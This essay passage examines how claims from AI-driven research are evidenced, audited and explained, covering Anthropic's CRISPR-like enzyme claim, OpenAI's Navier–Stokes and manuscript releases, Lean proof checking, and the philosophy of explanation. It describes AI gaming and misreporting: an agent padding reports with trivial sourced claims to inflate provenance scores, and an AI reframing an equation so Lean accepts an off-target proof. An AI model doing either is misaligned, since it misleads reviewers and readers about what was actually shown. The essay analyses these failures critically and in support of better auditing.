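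> E ⊩ C if and only if Sup(E, C) ⪰ Req(C)

Req(C) is the support a claim of C's kind needs, and Sup(E, C) is the support the evidence E gives C. The symbol ⪰ means "covers". Both Req and Sup depend on the field, and Sup also depends on who or what tested the evidence. A claim can be licensed but false, or true but not yet licensed.

Li ranks claims from L0, a possibility that an AI has proposed, to L6, a finding ready for practical use. L1 requires support from a model or simulation, L2 requires a controlled experiment, and L3 requires independent confirmation. Li warns that people mistake a complete set of research outputs for a strong discovery. A paper with working code, clear figures and full provenance may still have only L1 evidence, because provenance shows where a claim came from, not how strongly it can be stated.

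On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credited the company's AI agents with the discovery, made with "only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 and narrowed these down to 20. Next to the gene for one enzyme, an agent noticed a repeating pattern similar to that of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

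| Claim | What it requires | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A repeating pattern lies next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase | The sequences | Anyone who has them can look |
| Claude discovered a new enzyme system with little human direction | Evidence that the parts work together, a search for earlier work, and a record of what the agents had access to | Function unknown; a Copenhagen researcher says he had already found it |
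| The system is a new way to edit genes | Experiments in which it edits DNA | Not demonstrated |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company suspected the system "could represent a new gene editing mechanism". Taken literally, this is a hypothesis that Li would place at L0, and the evidence justifies it. But Li also asks authors to consider the stronger claim readers will take from a headline or announcement. Scripps News reports that shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly afterwards, so some investors may have understood the statement as something closer to the claim in the last row. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary, and the work had not been peer reviewed.

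The second row is disputed for another reason. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished research contains "essentially the same finding". He says in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. If he is right about the match, the pattern is more credible, but Anthropic's claim to have discovered it is weaker.

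A match does not show that the agents had seen the Copenhagen results, since two groups searching the same sequences may notice the same thing. An investigator could check the agents' logs to see whether any agent had opened a document describing the work. To find out whether the model had learned about it during training, the investigator would need Anthropic's records of the training data, because neither the logs nor the trained model contains a record of what the model learned from which text.

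Li lets each field decide what a claim requires, so an author who wants to make a strong claim can argue for weak requirements. Li also does not test whether the framework changes what authors write or what readers believe. Authors could easily adopt one of the framework's rules, which is to state beside each claim the stronger claim that their evidence does not support. Anthropic partly did this when it disclosed that the system's function was still unknown.

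### When passing the audit becomes the aim

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditing had spread through British public life partly because it reassured people, whether or not it uncovered anything. Auditors can't inspect everything a large organisation does, so they inspect its internal controls. The organisation learns to produce the documents auditors want. Its actual work may stay the same, or may change to suit the documents.

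Research is open to the same danger. A journal that requires a graph of claims, a log and a data file could end up checking only that the files exist. An agent can produce all three with almost no effort, so the ritual is easier to perform than it was for hospitals and universities in the 1990s.

A check that measures something real becomes less informative once people or programs optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Li warns that an agent built to maximise the score of its papers may produce work that is complete in form but weak as science. The invented report had 40 claims, 32 of them with a linked source, for a provenance coverage of 0.80. If the agent added 60 trivial claims, such as the boiling point of the solvent, and linked each to a handbook, coverage would rise to 0.92, but the same eight claims would still have no linked source. This can happen without anyone intending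 it, because developers who keep whichever version of an agent scores highest will tend to end up with one that pads its reports.

Random deep audits are probably the best defence. A journal would pick a few submitted papers at random and give each to specialists with no fixed checklist. They could ask for the logs of every session that used the data, run an analysis the authors had not reported, question the choice of measure or repeat an experiment. Because authors wouldn't know what the auditors would examine, they could prepare only by doing the work properly.

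Such audits need not cover many papers to deter people who cheat repeatedly. Suppose that a journal audits 10% of papers and that an audit finds a serious fault, if there is one, 80% of the time. One faulty paper has an 8% chance of being caught, but a laboratory that submits 20 faulty papers has an 81% chance of having at least one caught. Choosing papers at random also gives an estimate of how common faults are, which investigating only suspicious papers can't do. The estimate is rough if the sample is small. Even if perfect audits of 50 papers found no faults, as many as 6% of the journal's other papers could have them.

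The effort needed to audit a paper varies greatly between fields. Experts who checked outputs for Bai and colleagues took a little over two hours on each, so a computing journal could probably audit one paper in ten. In chemistry or biology, somebody would have to pay a second laboratory to repeat experiments, and that laboratory would get little credit for the work.

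## Mathematical proofs checked by machine but not yet understood

Checking can come closer to completeness in mathematics than in any other science, because a theorem follows if every step of its proof is correct. There are no instruments to calibrate or measurements to repeat in a second laboratory. In 2026, AI systems began to produce checked proofs faster than mathematicians can absorb them. Mathematicians who still object to a proof after it has passed the check must want something from it other than correctness.

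### What a proof assistant checks

To use a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes the exact statement of a theorem and the steps of its proof in a formal language. Lean passes both to its kernel, a small program that checks the proof against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects it if any step breaks them.

Lean includes tools that search for proofs, and a language model can also suggest steps, but whatever they produce must be checked by Lean's kernel, a small program that many experts have examined. A mathematician who doubts the model therefore needs to trust only the kernel.

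Lean's kernel guarantees only that a claim follows from Lean's definitions, which can differ from the usual ones. For example, the natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no negative numbers, and Lean defines subtraction on them as counting down, with the rule that one less than 0 is 0. To check the claim that 2 − 3 = 0, the kernel counts down three times from 2, reaching 1, then 0, then 0 again, and accepts the claim.

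Suppose that someone asks an AI for positive whole numbers a, b and c such that a³ + b³ = c³. Leonhard Euler showed in the eighteenth century that there are none. The AI moves c³ to the other side of the equation, as a schoolchild might, and returns this:

```lean
theorem sum_of_cubes :
    ∃ a b c : Nat, 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c ∧ a^3 + b^3 - c^3 = 0 :=
  ⟨1, 1, 2, by decide⟩
```

The first two lines state that such numbers exist, and the last line gives 1, 1 and 2. In ordinary arithmetic, 1 + 1 − 8 is −6, but in Lean's natural numbers it is 0, so the kernel accepts the proof. The theorem is true, but it is not about Euler's equation. If the AI had left the equation as a³ + b³ = c³, or used integers instead of natural numbers, the kernel would not have accepted any proof.

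The kernel can't detect a mismatch between a formal statement and what its author meant, because it has only the formal statement. A person has to compare the two. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes this as the step where an error produces "a theorem that is true and off target" without any visible failure. Such errors occur even in elementary mathematics. The benchmark miniF2F consists of olympiad, school and undergraduate exercises written in formal languages. The *MiniF2F* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, says that one later copy contains "many formal statement fixes", and Reservoir lists another copy with corrections.

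Authors can also bypass the kernel, deliberately or through carelessness. `sorry` lets Lean accept a step without a proof, a new axiom can assume the result, and `native_decide` requires trust in Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. noze searched for all three in the main files of a release of ten formal proofs and found none. A program can do that search in seconds, but comparing a formal statement with the intended one requires someone who knows the subject.

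### A fluid that breaks down

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move:

> ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity of the fluid at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces that cause it. The condition ∇ · u = 0 means the fluid doesn't compress. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, in which speeds grow without limit in a finite time.

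OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations in which a vortex spirals inwards and stretches "like spaghetti", speeding up as it shrinks while its total energy stays finite. A group of about 10,000 agents working at once found the solution, finishing 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. OpenAI also published a 166-page paper, which, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*, contains little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide.

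The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published documents narrow the claim in ways the announcement did not. One limit is clear from OpenAI's own description, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The Clay Institute's problem has four versions. Versions A and B ask for a proof that flows stay smooth without an outside force, while C and D ask for an example of a flow that breaks down and allow a force. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, which is enough to resolve the problem as the institute wrote it. But A and C could both be true, so an unforced fluid may still stay smooth forever.

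Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced a related result with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Theirs concerns the Euler equations, which are the same equations with the viscosity set to zero. OpenAI reports that its agents solved a version of that problem too:

| | With an outside force | Without an outside force |
|---|---|---|
| Zero viscosity (Euler) | Breakdown announced by Buckmaster and Alpöge | Breakdown announced by OpenAI |
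| Positive viscosity (Navier–Stokes) | Breakdown announced by OpenAI | Neither team claims a result |

A headline such as "AI solves Navier–Stokes" doesn't distinguish the two entries in the bottom row, but a formal statement has to.

Claims that no solution exists need particular care in Lean. If the author accidentally defines "solution" so strictly that nothing satisfies the definition, the kernel will accept a short proof of non-existence that is irrelevant to fluids. In January 2026, people writing in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026) were already discussing which formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem should count, because someone else had claimed a proof. A sceptic can now start by reading OpenAI's formal statement and its definitions, which should take much less time than reading the 166 pages.

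The outside review is unfinished. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the result was still subject to further scrutiny, though the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in it. In November, La Opinión's *La disputa entre matemáticos que aviva el temor* reported that the Clay Institute considered the problem apparently solved but expected its review to take time. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

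### The October manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers.

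OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the release includes Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* puts the share at about 42% of the main results. If each family has one main result, Lean has checked about 156 of them and about 216 remain unchecked. OpenAI warns that some of the results without a Lean version could contain errors. The day after the release, it removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, which left 719, but one day of corrections is little evidence of how many errors remain.

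Choosing 372 families out of 4,000 problems affects results with a Lean proof differently from those without one. In the invented yield experiment, reporting the best of 20 comparisons made that result far less convincing. Failed attempts don't weaken a formal proof in the same way, because the kernel doesn't accept one in 20 false statements. Manuscripts without a Lean version don't get this check. Thousands of attempts will include some proofs that are wrong but look right, and a quick reading won't catch them.

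As of October reports, nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed the release as a whole. The company had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel has not endorsed the findings. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the panel had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results. OpenAI published estimates of the computing power, but not the prompts or the model's name. These omissions don't affect a proof that has passed the kernel, but they make it harder to learn how the model works on problems or how often it fails.

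### Where the ideas came from

Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept their drafts in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. La Opinión reports that Buckmaster asked whether these drafts could have contributed to OpenAI's work, but stressed that he was not accusing anyone. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its publication. At first it added that anonymised data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Days later, it stated that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the two months before the announcement could not have influenced the system.

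A correct proof can't show whether the agents worked out the steps or took them from someone's drafts, because the kernel would accept the same steps either way. OpenAI points out that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's, and that its Euler result is for a fluid without an outside force. This is some evidence of independence, but two proofs that look different can still share an idea. As in the dispute over Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery, the best evidence would be the company's records of what the agents read and what went into the training data.

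OpenAI acknowledges that it began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and that it later realised one of the rumours concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. Even without details, such a rumour suggests that a problem may be within reach. The company recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with an outside force.

The question matters for future research as well as for credit. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the issue of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries. Researchers who decide they can't may keep their notes off those tools and lose the records the tools can make.

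### Solving problems as a proxy

In June 2026, the main public complaint about AI mathematics was still partly about errors. More than 150 mathematicians backed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which warned, according to The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities*, that AI could produce plausible but incorrect proofs that people would struggle to verify. Lean largely addresses this concern.

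Machine checking does much less to address the objection that followed in September. Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. By 16 September, more than 7,200 people had signed it. Its central claim, quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, is that a solved problem is merely a "tool and proxy" for mathematicians' real goal of understanding the ideas behind it. The medallists complain that companies rush to announce solutions without writing them up properly, identifying the new methods or citing earlier work. They don't reject AI, which they expect could speed up genuine mathematical study.

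Until recently, someone who solved a famous problem had almost always learned something new about it, so the number of solutions was a reasonable measure of insight. An AI company that uses open problems to compare its models with a competitor's can now raise that number without anyone gaining insight. Checking the proofs in Lean makes the count more accurate, but doesn't show that anyone has learned something from them.

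Terence Tao, who signed the letter, has long promoted both AI and formal proof. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, he argues that the amount of AI mathematicians can usefully adopt depends on how strictly they verify results. But he also thinks that when AI helps produce a proof, people can lose what they used to gain from finding one. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* notes that researchers who spend years on a problem also develop expertise, discover new questions and record instructive dead ends.

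By November, Tao's criticism had become harsher. *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the podcast *Hard Fork*, he described AI companies as treating proofs as an unwanted by-product of training. "They're sitting on this pile of toxic waste that they need to deal with," he said, adding that they do "some minimal cleanup". He also said that the models produce answers without understanding them and can't explain their proofs.

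OpenAI's October release gives this some support. The company published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families. It has since corrected mistakes, promised better exposition in future releases, and offered to fund workshops on understanding the major results. These steps help, but they leave most of the explaining to other people.

Some of the anger may come from self-interest. Hindustan Times asks whether mathematicians are defending their own position, and compares their fears to earlier ones about ballpoint pens and calculators. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but considers their letter naive. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that universities have spent decades judging mathematicians by their lists of papers. He finds it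 strange to reward output for so long and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue (2026), in *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era*, similarly suggest that if mathematicians can't separate the worth of their work from producing results, the problem may be how they think of the work. Both criticisms are fair, but neither is a reason to think the medallists are wrong about what mathematics is for.

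### Thurston and the four-colour theorem

The geometer William Thurston made much the same argument in "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994). He thought the inquiry should start with how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. In his view, they succeed if their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics, and they are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs".

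One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest of these. Such a map would have to contain at least one of almost 2,000 arrangements of countries, but the computer showed that it could not contain any of them, so no map needs a fifth colour. Nobody could check the computer's part by hand, and many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof.

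Thurston thought people were unhappy because the proof didn't tell them why four colours are enough, and that doubts about whether the theorem was true had little to do with it. He may have underestimated those doubts, because in the 1990s four other mathematicians who tried to check the proof found it easier to write their own, which needed only 633 arrangements. But later events support his main point. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof assistant could check from beginning to end, which removed any reasonable doubt, but mathematicians are still looking for a proof short enough for a person to follow without a computer.

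Thurston had also seen results arrive faster than explanations. Early in his career, he proved a series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book, and wrote them up in a style that assumed a lot of background. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it, because they had the impression that he was answering all its interesting questions. He thought plenty remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his methods and their background, and many people took up the subject.

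This happened even though the theorems were correct and their author understood them. A release of 722 manuscripts could discourage people in the same way in many subjects at once, and there would be no author to ask. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that Tao worries the rush is already hurting young mathematicians, who may lose years of work.

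### Working out the reason afterwards

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts in his response to the medallists that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that people can interpret a machine's proof later, as they often do with difficult human proofs. This may take "a village of mathematicians", who would have to decide which results are worth understanding. In March, Tao similarly suggested building libraries of rough, automatically generated proofs for people to refine.

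A formal proof is a good starting point for explaining why a theorem is true. A mathematician can delete an assumption and rerun the check to see which steps fail. She can also replace a long passage with a shorter one and immediately check whether the proof still holds. Software can graph the dependencies between steps, as leanblueprint does for human projects, and the graph may show that most of a long argument rests on one idea. She also knows that the theorem is true, so she won't waste time trying to explain a false result.

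Peter Scholze, another of the medallists who signed the letter, has benefited from formal proof. In 2020, he asked for help checking one of his own theorems in Lean because he was not certain of the proof. He wrote the following year that the project had taught him what made the argument work. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg similarly told a National Academies workshop in 2023 that the goal of formalising mathematics is to aid understanding, not to do away with informal reasoning. But Scholze had devised the proof himself and could answer the volunteers' questions. People who study a machine's proof may have nobody to ask, unless the model learns to explain its work. Doğan sees no reason to assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and stop there.

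The four-colour theorem is a less encouraging precedent. In the 50 years since it was proved, people have shortened the proof and reused its methods on other colouring problems, but they haven't found a simple reason why four colours are enough, and there may not be one. When a proof is secure, mathematicians can look for an explanation knowing that the result is true, but they may not find one.

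Nguyen also points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood, so building on a machine's proof would be nothing new. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, answer this kind of argument by noting that when a mathematician relies on a colleague's theorem, somebody in the community understands it and can answer questions about it, whereas nobody can do so for a machine's proof that no person understands. They would still let people use such results, but would record them as verified but not yet understood and give priority to explaining them. That label fits the Lean-checked part of OpenAI's release, but the rest does not yet count as verified.

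People still have to explain the results. If one specialist needed three months for each of the 372 families, explaining the whole release would take 93 years of specialists' time. The model needed the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing for the average result. Most prizes and jobs in mathematics have traditionally gone to whoever proves a theorem first, so a young researcher who spends three months explaining a machine's theorem may have little to show an employer.

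Nguyen's example of a proof too large for one person, the classification of finite simple groups, shows how long such work can take. The original proof took mathematicians several decades and fills thousands of pages. A small group has been rewriting it since it was finished, partly so that the knowledge is not lost when the people who have it die.

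## What explanations do for science

Mathematicians who want more than a checked proof rely on an argument that, if it works, applies to the rest of science too:

1. Science aims at understanding.
2. To understand why something happens, people need an explanation that they can grasp.
3. A set of verified claims does not by itself give them one.
4. So auditable outputs are not enough for science.

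Someone can accept the conclusion and still want every claim audited, because auditing can be necessary even if it isn't enough. But philosophers have disputed the first two premises, and whether the third is true depends on what the verified claims are about.

### An oracle that is always right

Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but gives no reasons. It might supply a vaccine against a new virus or the structure of a protein. People would use its answers, and Heidari and Mohseni think they should. But nobody could explain why the vaccine worked, or continue the research if the oracle disappeared. They conclude that people in this position would know a great deal but would lack the understanding that science is meant to give them.

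An instrumentalist would reply that the loss doesn't matter, because theories are tools for predicting and controlling what happens, and a tool that works needs no further justification. Doctors sometimes take this attitude. They used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds a related view, constructive empiricism. Lipton (2000) describes it in *Inference to the Best Explanation* as the view that evidence can give us reason to believe that a theory is right about everything observable, but not that it is right about unobservable things. A constructive empiricist can find explanations useful without treating them as discoveries about hidden causes.

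Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons for wanting understanding anyway. They consider it valuable in itself, which an instrumentalist denies. They also argue that a society can't contest what it doesn't understand, and so can't govern itself. This is too strong, since a town can reject a pesticide because trials showed that it kills bees, without knowing how.

Their remaining reason is harder for an instrumentalist to dismiss, because it concerns prediction and control. People who understand a system can anticipate and correct its failures. Unlike the oracle, a real predictor works under some conditions and fails under others, and its past record may not show where it will fail. In the invented yield experiment, a chemist who knew that the additive kept catalyst particles apart would not expect it to help a dissolved catalyst. If she knew only that it added 4.1 points, she would have to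 test it with a dissolved catalyst to find out.

The instrumentalist can reply that this makes understanding a means to better prediction, not an aim. But the argument requires only the weaker premise that science does worse without understanding. She can still object to the cost, and Heidari and Mohseni concede that explaining a treatment that works uses money that could have been spent on finding another.

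Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, worries about theories that predict accurately but that no human can understand. He compares them to chess programs, whose moves even the best players can't always explain. He argues that readable theories let people find errors, form new hypotheses by analogy, explain results to outsiders and connect different fields. The chess comparison is less gloomy than he intends, because players have learned a great deal from studying the programs' games. But a player can play out a puzzling move in minutes, while a chemist may need months to explore what a puzzling theory implies.

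### What it takes to understand something

Strevens (2013) argues in *No Understanding without Explanation* that a person understands a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a correct explanation of it. Grasping an explanation requires more than knowing it. Suppose that Newton's theory of gravity is correct, and that someone knows its laws and has learned from a reliable source that, under certain conditions, they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion. If she can't see how they entail Kepler's laws, Strevens thinks that she doesn't understand Kepler's laws. A mathematician who trusts a proof because Lean has checked it, but hasn't followed it herself, is in much the same position.

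Strevens also requires the explanation to be correct. Young earth creationists believe that a great flood formed the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may grasp every part of this account and feel that they understand the canyon, but they don't, because the account is false. Research on illusions of understanding suggests that readers of a false AI explanation could have the same feeling.

An explanation can be correct without every sentence in it being literally true. The ideal gas model sets the long-range forces between molecules to zero, although real molecules exert them. Strevens interprets this as the claim that those forces make no difference to the approximate truth of Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume. An auditor who checked the model sentence by sentence might mistake its simplifications for errors and reject a good explanation.

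The philosopher Henk de Regt puts more weight on what scientists can do. By his criterion, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that fits the evidence, is consistent, and draws on an intelligible theory. Scientists find a theory intelligible if its qualities make it easy for them to use, which depends partly on their skills. As a test, de Regt proposes that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise, without exact calculation, what kinds of consequences it has.

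De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, apply this account to nine fields. It fits chemistry well. Chemists can often explain with hardly any equations why a metal clumps in one solvent and not in another, and they switch between contradictory theories when each helps with part of a problem. The account fits psychology less well, because many psychological theories make unclear predictions. For psychology, De Regt and colleagues would broaden the criterion to include explanations of how something could happen, and they expect biology to need several different tests. These changes make the account more realistic, but if each field can have its own test, it is hard to see what could count against the general account.

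The two accounts treat false theories differently. Strevens denies that chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released, understood combustion. By de Regt's criterion they might have, as long as the theory was consistent and fitted the evidence. But de Regt's test is easier to apply to a reader. Someone could ask the chemist with the clumping paragraph what would happen if she used larger catalyst particles or stopped the reaction early. She would fail if she could only repeat the word "clumping". Good answers would show that she could use the explanation, but not that the particles clump.

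Some philosophers think that people can understand something without having an explanation of it. Lipton's example, which Strevens discusses, is an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Someone who plays with one may come to see why planets sometimes appear to move backwards in the sky, but be unable to put the reason into words. Lipton argues that an explanation must be something people can communicate, so this person understands without having one. Strevens replies that the person grasps a correct explanation but can't state it.

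This is partly a dispute about the word "explanation", and defining an explanation as whatever produces understanding would not settle it. Skow argues in *Against understanding (as a condition on explanation)* that philosophers can't use that idea to judge theories of explanation. But the orrery shows that understanding need not come from prose. An AI system might help a chemist more with a simulation she can adjust than with another paragraph.

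In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) recall that two decades ago some researchers dismissed simulations as not "real" theory. Simulations are now accepted in astronomy, and the paper suggests that opaque AI models could be too. Ting and colleagues favour "pragmatic understanding", the skill of using knowledge and tools reliably for scientific aims, and they treat this skill as a matter of degree.

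Users of a simulation still have to work out how it produces its results. De Regt and colleagues describe a simulation of a black hole tearing a star apart. It predicted a bubble of gas around the star, with a surface at the right temperature to emit the visible and ultraviolet light that astronomers had observed. To understand the light, astrophysicists also need to see how the simulation's assumptions produce the bubble. So the premise that people need an explanation holds in a modified form. They need to grasp how one thing depends on another, but a written account is only one way to do that.

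### Whether an argument graph already explains

An argument graph, such as Ma's blueprint, contains reasons to believe a claim, which may not be the reasons why it is true. Lipton gives the example of a star whose light is redder than expected because the star is moving away from the earth. The motion explains the colour, while the colour is the astronomer's evidence for the motion:

| Relation | From | To | Question it answers |
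|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | The light is redder than expected | The star is moving away | Why believe it? |
| Explains | The star is moving away | The light is redder than expected | Why does it happen? |

Lipton considers this circle harmless. But a diagram with only the support arrow leaves out the explanation. Ma's five edge types don't include "explains", so the blueprint for the yield experiment would have to use an "expands" edge to connect clumping to the higher yield.

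This is easy to fix, since Ma lets each field change the vocabulary. Strevens treats an explanation as a set of statements with a certain structure, and on one theory he mentions, it can be a causal graph. A chemist could therefore add an edge from "the additive keeps the particles apart" to "the yield rises" and give that edge its own evidence. The result might explain the reaction better than the paragraph did, because she could see which causal steps nobody had tested.

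A graph of this kind could contain a complete explanation that nobody understands. When about 20 people translated the proof of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture into Lean, many could contribute without understanding the whole. Dividing the work this way helps with checking, but it also means a result can pass without any checker understanding why it holds. Similarly, a reader can finish a correct paragraph without understanding it. So it is true that verified claims don't supply an explanation by themselves, but that is no reason to prefer a paragraph to a graph.

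Sometimes a scientist can have explanation and certainty together. The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2. One proof shows that the formula holds for 1, and that if it holds for any number it also holds for the next. Anyone can check this proof, but it doesn't seem to explain where the formula comes from. Another proof, for the numbers up to 100, pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99, and so on. This makes 50 pairs that each add to 101, for a total of 5,050. From this proof, a reader can see where the formula comes from and why pairing works for any evenly spaced list.

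De Regt and colleagues mention the philosopher Mark Steiner's proposal that an explanatory proof derives a theorem from a property that characterises the object the theorem is about. The proposal has technical problems, but there is a real difference between proofs that explain and proofs that don't. Lean could check both proofs of the sum, so choosing the explanatory one would not make the result less reliable. For many machine-made proofs, no explanatory alternative is available yet.

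### Explaining a model instead of the world

When scientists have an accurate model but no explanation, they often try to extract one from the model. They use software that reports which features of the data influenced the model's predictions, and treat those features as clues to how the world works. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this inference fails even if the model is perfectly reliable and the report perfectly faithful. Scientists test reliability by comparing predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the report with the model. Neither test compares the model's inner workings with those of the phenomenon.

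In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral respiratory infection in chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, but maps of the regions that influenced their output showed that they relied partly on the markers that indicate the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the markers helped to reveal the source. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

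The maps described the networks correctly, but they highlighted a marker in the same way they highlighted a diseased lung. To tell the two apart, the researchers needed to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

Testing at more hospitals can't expose every shortcut. Suppose infected patients lie in a slightly different position from healthy ones at every hospital the researchers can reach. A network that detects the position will then make the same predictions as one that detects the disease. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have to find a ward where everyone lies the same way, or alter an image, and they would do that only if they already suspected that the network was relying on position.

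Even a model with no such flaw could work differently from the phenomenon. Two computer programs can sort every list correctly, one by repeatedly picking out the smallest item and the other by merging shorter sorted lists. Their outputs always match, but a faithful description of one program does not explain how the other works.

Oh and Jin's argument is sound, but it also applies to theories written by humans, which could make perfect predictions and still be wrong about the underlying causes. A chemist, however, usually builds a proposed mechanism from causes she has reason to believe in, while training rewards a network for any pattern that predicts. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful report can suggest how a phenomenon might work, provided that established theory, other evidence or a possible experiment gives scientists a reason to take the suggestion seriously.

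### Lovely explanations and likely ones

Many scientists would say that a good explanation is a reason to believe a theory. Darwin argued for natural selection partly on the grounds that it explained so much. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. In Lipton's version, scientists infer the best of the available competing explanations, if it is good enough.

The "best" explanation could mean the most likely one or the one that would provide the most understanding if it were correct, which Lipton calls the "loveliest". Someone who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is almost certainly right, but has explained very little. Similarly, "the additive raises the yield because it has yield-raising properties" is a likely explanation if the gain is real. The clumping account is much lovelier, but in the invented example nobody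 has shown that it is likely.

Lipton claims that scientists use an explanation's loveliness as a guide to how likely it is. They prefer explanations that cover many phenomena, make precise predictions, specify a mechanism, unify separate facts or simplify the overall picture. This claim is more interesting than the advice to infer the likeliest explanation, which is useless without a way to identify it. A critic can reply that precise predictions that come true are evidence anyway, and that loveliness adds nothing. Lipton answers that the close match between what scientists find lovely and what they judge likely needs explaining, and that his account explains it. This supports his claim about how scientists reason but doesn't show that lovely explanations tend to be true, and Lipton admits that the justification for using loveliness as a guide is unclear.

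Van Fraassen raised a different difficulty, the bad lot objection. As Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, puts it, we may have no reason to think that any of the available explanations is true. Probability makes the point clearer:

> Pr(best is true) = Pr(list contains the truth) × Pr(best is true | list contains the truth)

Suppose an agent proposes five competing explanations, and there is a 30% chance that the true one is among them. If the agent ranks the true one first 80% of the time when it is on the list, its top choice has a 24% chance of being true. Even perfect ranking would raise this only to 30%. Co-Scientist ranked the right explanation first for José Penadés, but he knew it was on the list because his team had already done the experiments.

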